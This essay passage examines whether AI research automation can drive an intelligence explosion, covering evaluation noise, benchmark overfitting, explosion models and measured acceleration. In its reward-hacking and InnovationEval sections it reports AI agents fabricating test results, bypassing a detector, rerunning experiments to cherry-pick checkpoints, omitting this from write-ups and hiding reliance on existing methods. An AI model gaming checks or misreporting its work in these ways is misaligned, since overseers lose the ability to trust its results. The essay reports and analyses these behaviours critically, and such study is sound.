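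This takes 190 runs, and the best useless change again looks only about 0.5 points better. The researcher has to ignore the first scores, because luck helped those ten changes qualify. But a change that really adds one point has only about a 40% chance of getting into the top ten, so the plan will miss many genuine improvements.

Short tests are easy to repeat. According to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, the best earlier program for training a small image classifier to 94% accuracy takes 1.98 seconds, so 200 runs take less than seven minutes. Bakouch (2026), in *the era of (auto) research*, described a search in which a new record counts only if it passes a statistical threshold, which is meant to rule out a lucky seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a training run). In one contest to train a language model in as few steps as possible, the leaderboard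 had accepted a baseline at 3,250 steps, but it needed 3,290 under stricter checks by the company Prime Intellect.

However, repeating a test cannot show whether a change helps only on the problems in that test. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best Polyglot agent solved 38.0% of the 50 problems used to select it, but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. The 50 problems were not unusually easy, since the original agent scored about 14% on both. The most likely explanation is that the search had favoured changes that happened to work on those 50. Further runs of the whole system gave similar scores on the same problems, so repetition alone would not have exposed this.

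Held-out tests, which use problems that played no part in selection, can expose overfitting. Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested the best agent from each of two runs on the benchmark used in the other. The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's 14.2%. The agent from the Polyglot run scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the original. Some of each agent's improvement carried over, but the second gain, 4.5 points, is small compared with the 30 points the system gained when it selected agents on SWE-bench itself.

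Held-out problems are an independent check only as long as nobody uses them to choose between versions. If a researcher tries 100 versions on them and reports the best, the problems have become another selection test.

### Higher scores without better systems

Some changes raise the score reliably, even on new problems, by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator. AI researchers call this reward hacking. Repeated runs don't reveal it, because the score is high every time.

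Zhang, Hu and colleagues came across a misleading test while trying to fix a different fault in the Darwin Gödel Machine. When its record of past work became very long, the system's language model sometimes reported convincingly that all the tests had passed, without having run any. The researchers gave the system the new objective of stopping this fabrication and ran it for 150 rounds. A detector searched each agent's logs for invented results, and an agent could score up to 2.

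One agent scored 1.67 by partly solving the problem. Another scored a perfect 2.0 by bypassing the detector. The system would therefore have been more likely to build on the agent that cheated. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, which made such cheating less common but did not prevent it.

AIDE² also let its agent see public scores but hid the private ones that decided which versions survived, according to the Chinese blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026) in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*. A version that exploited a quirk of the public test would gain nothing unless the same trick worked on the private one. Huxiu reports that the rate of reward hacking on a held-out set of tasks fell from 55% to 32%, although the system had not selected for this directly.

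This is encouraging, but a rate of 32% is still high. Other parts of the agent also changed, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from the hidden scores. A hidden test can also share a flaw with the visible one, and then the same trick will work on both.

### InnovationEval

High costs, lucky results and inflated claims all appeared in InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked whether an AI could invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method people had recently published in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

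The first two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each got 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips and had to beat a strong existing method. They had to think of ideas, write the code, run experiments and decide what to try next.

Neither came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of it but made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar running times and excluded gains achieved by breaking the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even this improvement seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

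Both models nevertheless reported progress. When their ideas failed, they repeated almost identical training runs and used the best results, which is the error of the 100 useless changes. Their working notes show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model). Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also overstated how original their methods were. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check every result carefully, which reduces the benefit of automating the work.

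Lack of insight was not the only obstacle. Owen and Bye also tested models that already knew about SDPO:

- GPT-6 Astra, whose newer training data probably included the paper, got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It did not say that it had based its work on an existing method.
- Fable 5.1, which also seemed to know the paper, began to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly.
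- Fable 5 tried again with the text of the paper in front of it.

None of them matched the published result. A model can therefore have complete content foresight, meaning that it can read the answer, and still fail to make it work.

Fable 5.1's attempt shows another way a test can mislead. A good idea may fail because of a mistake in the code or a badly chosen setting. A researcher with strong reasons to believe in the idea will look for the mistake, whereas a search that follows only the scores will drop the idea. So outcome foresight can be useful even after a test, by helping a researcher decide when to doubt a bad result.

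InnovationEval has covered only one published method so far, and the comparison is rather harsh. Epoch AI picked a project that had succeeded, but many human projects fail, so another human team with the same 3,000 hours might have failed too. Other searches have done better against easier standards. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes an evolutionary search, guided by real experimental results, that found a post-training method scoring 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for a standard method.

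Newer models may also do better, so the figure of 15% may soon be out of date. *The Epoch Brief* for November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has set a record on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, though this does not establish that it can invent training methods. Evidence from other tasks is less encouraging. In a November test described in Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026), five models had 12 hours to devise their own experiments and measures of success, and all of them fell short of the target.

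### A faster algorithm for 3-SAT

In October 2026, a week after Epoch AI published its results, an internal Claude model found the core of a faster algorithm for the famous 3-SAT problem. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that the model had no human input.

A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, such as "A is true or B is false or C is true". Each condition involves three variables, and the task is to find out whether some choice of values meets all the conditions. With 100 variables there are about 10^30 choices. Many results in computer science relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. The new algorithm refutes this hypothesis because its running time grows more slowly than that.

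Nobody could establish this by timing the algorithm, because the claim covers every possible list of conditions, however long. It requires a proof, which a computer can check exactly. OpenAI separately refuted the same hypothesis with a proof that Lean had checked, and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

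Checking a proof in Lean avoids most of the problems with training experiments. It takes little compute compared with a large training run, and it gives the same answer every time, so rerunning it cannot get a bad proof accepted. A model can also try thousands of wrong proofs without making the checker more likely to accept one. Because the proof covers problems of every size, researchers don't have to guess whether a small-scale result will hold at a larger scale. They still have to check that the statement in Lean is the one they meant to prove.

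The contrast with InnovationEval suggests that good tests matter a great deal, but the comparison is not controlled. Anthropic used an internal model, which may have been more capable than the ones Epoch AI tested. Companies are also more likely to announce the problems their models solve than the ones they fail to solve.

### Which parts of AI research have good tests

Speeding up software is probably the part of AI research closest to the 3-SAT case. Timing the new code shows whether it is faster, and comparing its output with the old code's can catch many errors. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) used such a task: people worked with an AI model to speed up a program that trains another model. People with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight.

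Early versions of AIDE² reported false speed-ups on programs for AI chips, according to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷. A program can finish sooner by skipping part of the calculation, so the test has to check the program's answers as well as its running time.

Small changes to training recipes are an intermediate case. The score is clear and a researcher can repeat short runs to reduce the noise, but only larger runs can show whether the gain lasts. New training methods like those in InnovationEval are harder to test, because each trial takes longer and a failure may come from the code or the idea.

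Other research has no obvious score. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) had to construct one for its 310 tasks, in which an AI tries to reproduce a missing figure from a published paper by running real experiments. Another AI system judges the attempt against criteria written for that task, and only the judge sees the original figure. This makes automatic feedback possible, but the judge can make mistakes that a proof checker cannot. This method also depends on someone having already done the research, so it can't judge a new discovery in the same way.

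Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that the harder parts of research limit how much the easy ones can help. For example, if AI can do half of the work, measured by time spent, 100 times as fast, and the other half takes as long as before, the whole process becomes only about twice as fast.

But progress on the easy parts can also make the hard ones cheaper. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which combines language models with automatic scoring, made one important calculation in the training of the company's Gemini models 23% faster. This shortened the whole training process by about 1%, as 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 notes. That saves enough for only one extra run in every hundred, so many such improvements would be needed before large training runs were cheap enough to use freely in a search.

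## How far intelligence explosion arguments depend on foresight

A search that waits for resource-intensive tests can still find improvements, but an intelligence explosion also requires them to come quickly. Most arguments for an explosion assume much less than an AI that can plan its discoveries in advance. The limits on foresight would count heavily against arguments that did assume this.

In 1965, Good based his argument for an intelligence explosion on a machine's skill at designing machines. The philosopher David Chalmers based his on methods of building AI that people can extend, in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). Yudkowsky compared AI research with evolution in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). More recently, Tom Davidson and colleagues at the research group Forethought modelled the returns on research effort. The philosopher Toby Ord explains and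 criticises their work in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

| Argument | Main premise | Least foresight it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Good | A machine that surpasses people in every intellectual activity is better at designing machines | No more than human designers have |
| Chalmers | People will build AI by a method they can extend, and more intelligence brings proportionately more design ability | Return foresight |
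| Yudkowsky | Intelligent designers can improve minds more easily than evolution did | Some outcome foresight |
| Davidson and colleagues | Gains in efficiency add research effort faster than discoveries get harder | None |

### Good and Chalmers

Good's machine surpasses people in every intellectual activity, including choosing experiments, so by definition it would foresee outcomes better than they do. But the argument doesn't depend on this advantage. Human designers rely on fallible judgment and a lot of testing, and a machine that did the same things better would also design better machines.

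Good's next step, that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, is weaker. An explosion also requires the improvements to be large enough and to come soon enough. A machine that took ten years to design a successor 1% better than itself would fit the earlier part of the argument, but the result would not be an explosion.

Chalmers calls a method of building intelligent systems extendible if people can easily improve the method to produce more intelligent systems. Having children produces intelligent beings, but parents have no obvious way to improve the method. Training a neural network is probably extendible, since its designers can use more data, train for longer or use a better learning rule. They need some reason to expect that a change will help, but they don't have to know which change will work best.

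Chalmers adds a proportionality thesis to get from one improvement to an explosion. As Thorstad explains it, any gain in intelligence brings a proportional gain in skill at designing intelligent systems. Suppose a system is 10% more intelligent than its designer. If the thesis holds, it can design a successor that is another 10% more intelligent, and after 25 rounds the total gain is more than tenfold. If each round's percentage gain is only half the previous one (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), the total gain levels off at about 21%.

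As evidence, Chalmers claims that a fairly small advantage in ability over an average person let Turing design a computer, when the average person would have produced nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easiest discoveries remained. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design a computer. This second objection bears on foresight because part of what set Turing apart may have been research taste, and an AI could become more intelligent in other ways without gaining as much of it.

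### Yudkowsky's comparison with evolution

Yudkowsky's argument relies more on foresight. He mainly asks whether an AI that uses its intelligence to improve itself gains enough from doing so to keep improving. He uses evolution as a guide to how hard it is to improve a mind, and he expects engineers to find it easier because they can look ahead.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is the freely rotating wheel. Wheels are very efficient, but evolution has produced them only a few times because useful intermediate forms are rare. An engineer can imagine the whole wheel and correct problems before building anything. Evolution is also slow to spread improvements. By his calculation, a gene that gives a 3% advantage takes about 875 generations to spread through a population of 500,000, and has only a 6% chance of doing so. He expects blind selection to get stuck in places where "deliberate foresight,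 consequentialist back-chaining, and learned abstraction would carry steadily onward."

The engineer's advantage is outcome foresight, the ability to judge a design before building it. A search can get some of this benefit in another way. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept weaker agents in an archive and sometimes built on them, which got it past drops in its score.

Yudkowsky's evidence that minds can keep improving is the fossil record of human ancestors, where he sees no sign that each further gain in intelligence took ten times as long as the one before. Mutation and selection produced those gains without foresight. He relies on foresight only for the further claim that an AI should do better than evolution did. He even allows that an explosion might begin with "a soup of self-modifying systems governed by a fitness evaluator", which is a search.

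One weakness of the comparison is that evolution tested enormous numbers of whole organisms at once. Engineers who have better ideas but can run only a few slow tests lack that advantage, and they cannot determine from the fossil record how much it helped evolution.

### A model of returns on research

Davidson and colleagues leave foresight out altogether. As Ord describes their model, AI can already do research as well as people, and A stands for how efficiently it uses computing power. With a fixed stock of chips, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers that the chips can run. The rate at which A improves is

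δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the amount of research labour, and δ is each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. β is greater than zero and allows for discoveries getting harder to find. Because L grows in step with A, progress accelerates if λ is larger than β.

For example, suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5. Each doubling of A doubles the workforce, but because some work is duplicated, effective effort rises only 1.74 times. The next doubling needs 1.41 times as much effort, so it takes about 19% less time. If β is 1 instead, it needs twice as much effort and takes about 15% longer, so there is no explosion.

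Better foresight would raise δ, because researchers would waste fewer experiments. If δ doubled once and then stayed the same, every doubling of A would take half as long, but successive doublings would still get shorter only if λ exceeded β. So in this model a one-off gain in foresight speeds up an explosion but cannot start one, though foresight that kept improving along with the AI could.

Ord points out that the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour rather than in intelligence. Even unlimited labour might not help much with problems whose answers nobody can score.

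### Trying, breaking and fixing

A critic could still object that AI research depends on judgment about what to try, which AI lacks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that progress would accelerate and compound even if Claude never acquired good research taste. People could spend most of their time setting direction while Claude did the rest. Anthropic believes that most progress comes from trying things and fixing what breaks. If so, the speed of research depends mainly on how many experiments researchers can run and how soon they get results.

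Anthropic's evidence includes a test in which Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

In another project, Claude agents looked for ways to let a weaker model supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

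These results support the claim about speed better than the claim about compounding. Anthropic puts direction-setting at a single-digit percentage of the work. If it is 5% and Claude did the other 95% instantly, research would go 20 times as fast and then stop accelerating. To go further, people would have to make decisions faster, each decision would have to cover more work, or Claude would have to make some of the decisions. Anthropic sees early signs of Claude doing so, but counting on this amounts to expecting Claude to acquire research taste.

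The opposite view is that a few rare ideas matter most. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, argues that the transformer made a huge difference, but that all later improvements to the core learning algorithm combined have probably increased training efficiency by less than a factor of ten since 2018. Five well-known refinements together contributed a factor of less than 1.5.

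The post also explains how one big idea can look like steady progress. Suppose the transformer's advantage over older designs is ten times as great for models of 2025 size as for models of 2018 size. Someone who tracked efficiency over those seven years could then report a tenfold improvement in algorithms, even if nobody had invented anything new in that time.

However, the post contains some evidence for Anthropic's side. Karpathy's program nanochat matches the performance of the 2019 model GPT-2 and costs about 600 times less to train. The post's rough breakdown attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to tuning the code for the hardware and 8 to better data. The last three multiply to 100, and none of that gain came from another idea as big as the transformer. The writer disclaims any expertise in training language models, so these are loose estimates.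 Some of the gains are also limited, since tuning can't raise a chip's utilization above 100%.

An intelligence explosion could still happen if it required rare ideas, and according to the same post, a new kind of AI could cause a sudden one. But its timing would then depend on an idea that a search through small changes might not find.

Current agents also have trouble learning from results, which is a separate problem from predicting them. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a study in which agents worked on the research questions of unpublished conference papers, and the papers' authors graded the work. The agents managed the engineering but did not change course when an approach had plainly failed. This weakness would hold back self-improvement by search at least as much as self-improvement that follows a plan.

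### Discoveries that get harder

Thorstad's main objections apply whether an AI plans or searches. The first is that good ideas become harder to find. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. From 1971 to 1991, rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad argues that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with AI does not remove it.

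Foresight can partly offset a fall in the share of candidate improvements that help. If that share drops from one in 200 to one in 2,000, an AI can restore the original odds by discarding nine-tenths of the candidates without losing any good ones. But it has to become ten times as selective again with each further tenfold drop.

Davidson and colleagues already use β to allow for discoveries getting harder, so how fast this happens matters more than whether it does. One of Thorstad's own examples suggests that the effect can be mild. Between 1971 and 2014, semiconductor research productivity fell 18-fold while chip capacity kept doubling about every two years. Over those 21 or 22 doublings, each needed only about 14% more research effort than the last. If AI research were similar, a workforce that doubled with each doubling of efficiency would easily keep up with the rising difficulty.

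AI research may not be similar, and the drug figures look much worse. Chip companies also needed new factories that cost billions of dollars, which extra researchers could not replace. This illustrates Thorstad's second objection, that a single bottleneck can hold back the whole process. His examples include mining, building factories, generating power and waiting for a test to finish.

### Why generation time matters

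In some models of an intelligence explosion, capability passes every finite level before a certain date. Ord calls this singular growth. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a simple example in 1985. Suppose AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. Running on the faster computers, they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity, but such a model might describe part of a real explosion well.

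Ord shows that this kind of growth is harder to get than many recent models suggest, because self-improvement happens in separate cycles. However large the gain from each cycle, a finite number of cycles produces a finite capability. Singular growth therefore requires infinitely many cycles in a finite time, and so the generation time has to fall towards zero quickly enough. He proves that growth is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

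- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The gains add up without limit.

If successive cycles take 1 month, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, infinitely many fit into two months. If they take 1 month, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit, so growth never reaches a singularity, although about 91,000 cycles would still fit into the first year. Larger gains per cycle cannot produce a singularity if cycle times shrink too slowly.

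Capability also can't become infinite in a finite time if every cycle of improvement takes at least some fixed amount of time. Suppose each cycle multiplies an AI's capability by 1.5. The first cycle takes three months, two to design a change and one to test it. Each new version designs twice as fast as the last, but a test always takes at least a month, so no cycle can be shorter than that.

- If the AI never got faster at design, it would complete four cycles a year and become about five times as capable.
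- With faster design, it completes eight cycles in the first year and becomes about 26 times as capable.
- After that, design takes almost no time, and 12 cycles a year make it about 130 times as capable each year.

Growth accelerates at first and then settles into a steady exponential. It can't reach infinity in finite time, because at most 12 tests fit in a year. Ord thinks this is quite plausible, with capability eventually levelling off as it nears some ceiling.

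Exponential growth can be fast. Thorstad points out that at 2% a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. If growth were instead by half each month, it would take about 17 months. Ord warns that AI could be dangerous even if it only made research ten times as fast, which would fit a decade of progress into each year.

Foresight matters to intelligence explosion arguments because it can let an AI skip testing its changes. Suppose an AI adopts one untested change a day. Seven in ten of these changes multiply its capability by 1.5, and the other three divide it by 1.5. In ten days it becomes about five times as capable. If it instead tested each change for a month and kept only the good ones, it would become about 17 times as capable after ten changes, but this would take ten months.

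The fast route works only while no mistake is irreversible and the AI's predictions stay better than chance. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, a predictor that received no new results fell below chance as the proposals changed. Occasional tests would help, and growth could still be much faster than if every change were tested.

If a test takes at least a month, only finitely many fit into any finite period. An AI on course for singular growth, which has a vertical asymptote, would therefore have to stop testing altogether at some point and make infinitely many later changes on prediction alone, unless tests kept getting shorter without limit. Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times could shrink like that. An AI can redesign a scaffold in seconds, but better pretraining takes months and a new way of making chips can take decades. He expects the fastest loops to run out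 of improvements quickly if everything else stays the same.

### Whether scarce chips would block acceleration

Tests also use chips, which an AI can't produce just by thinking. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well research labour can replace computing power. Two versions of their model gave opposite answers. In one, labour and computing power were substitutes, so more researchers could keep progress going with the same chips. The other accounted for experiments growing along with the largest models and found that the two were complements, so extra researchers would mostly wait for chips.

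Growth in research output depends heavily on whether labour can replace computing. Suppose research labour grows 100-fold while the stock of chips stays the same. If labour and computing are equally important and can partly replace each other, output might grow tenfold (the square root of 100). If every experiment needs fixed amounts of both and the chips are already fully in use, output doesn't grow at all.

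One reply to the worry about chips is that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. This is true if the experiments stay the same size, but researchers may need larger experiments to learn about larger models. Another reply is that researchers can learn a great deal from small models, which helps only when the results carry over to larger ones.

The two sides disagree partly about foresight. Labour can replace computing only if thinking can replace some testing, for example if researchers choose better experiments, design smaller ones or learn more from each result. One run chosen by a good predictor can be worth five or six chosen at random. Whitfill and Wu used data from a period when people did nearly all of the research. If AI models become much better than people at choosing experiments, chips may limit progress less than we would expect from those data, though chips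 will still limit it as long as some large experiments are necessary.

### Measured acceleration

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt so far to measure how much AI speeds up AI research. METR's staff spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

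METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models.

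If AI really has doubled the pace, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. Her reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Capability grows through more training compute and through better algorithms. If each used to supply half of the growth, and only algorithmic progress has accelerated, it has to be three times as fast for the total to double.
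2. Better algorithms come from labour and from computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, three times the progress takes nine times the labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour still.

Cotra allows for other assumptions at each step and estimates a speed-up of very roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times. Self-reports may overstate the speed-up, and Anthropic thought an earlier staff estimate of four times was somewhat too high.

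If METR is right that AI doubled the pace by speeding up labour, the shortage of chips has not been a strict limit so far, unless Anthropic's computing power for experiments also grew unusually fast. Under a strict limit, extra labour would achieve nothing without extra chips. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Figures from OpenAI show an even sharper change. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's results since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of those results for METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and then about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year.

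AI may not be the reason for this change. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. The loss figures alone cannot rule this out. They also don't measure gains from later stages of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

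Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan explains that loss leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches models skills such as writing code and solving science problems. A loss curve also doesn't show why loss fell. Larger training runs, a few large ideas or thousands of small fixes could all lower it, and either people or AI models could have come up with the ideas and fixes.

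None of these measurements separates ideas that AI proposed from human ideas that AI carried out faster. The other public evidence points mostly to faster execution. One Anthropic employee said that currently "humans have ideas, and the models are able to implement, test and evaluate" them about ten times as fast. In InnovationEval, models working alone fell far short of a method that people had invented. The agents in the supervision project designed all their own experiments, but people gave them the problem and the scoring metric. If execution accounts for most of the speed-up, AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic without much foresight of its own, and the supply of good human ideas may become the next bottleneck.
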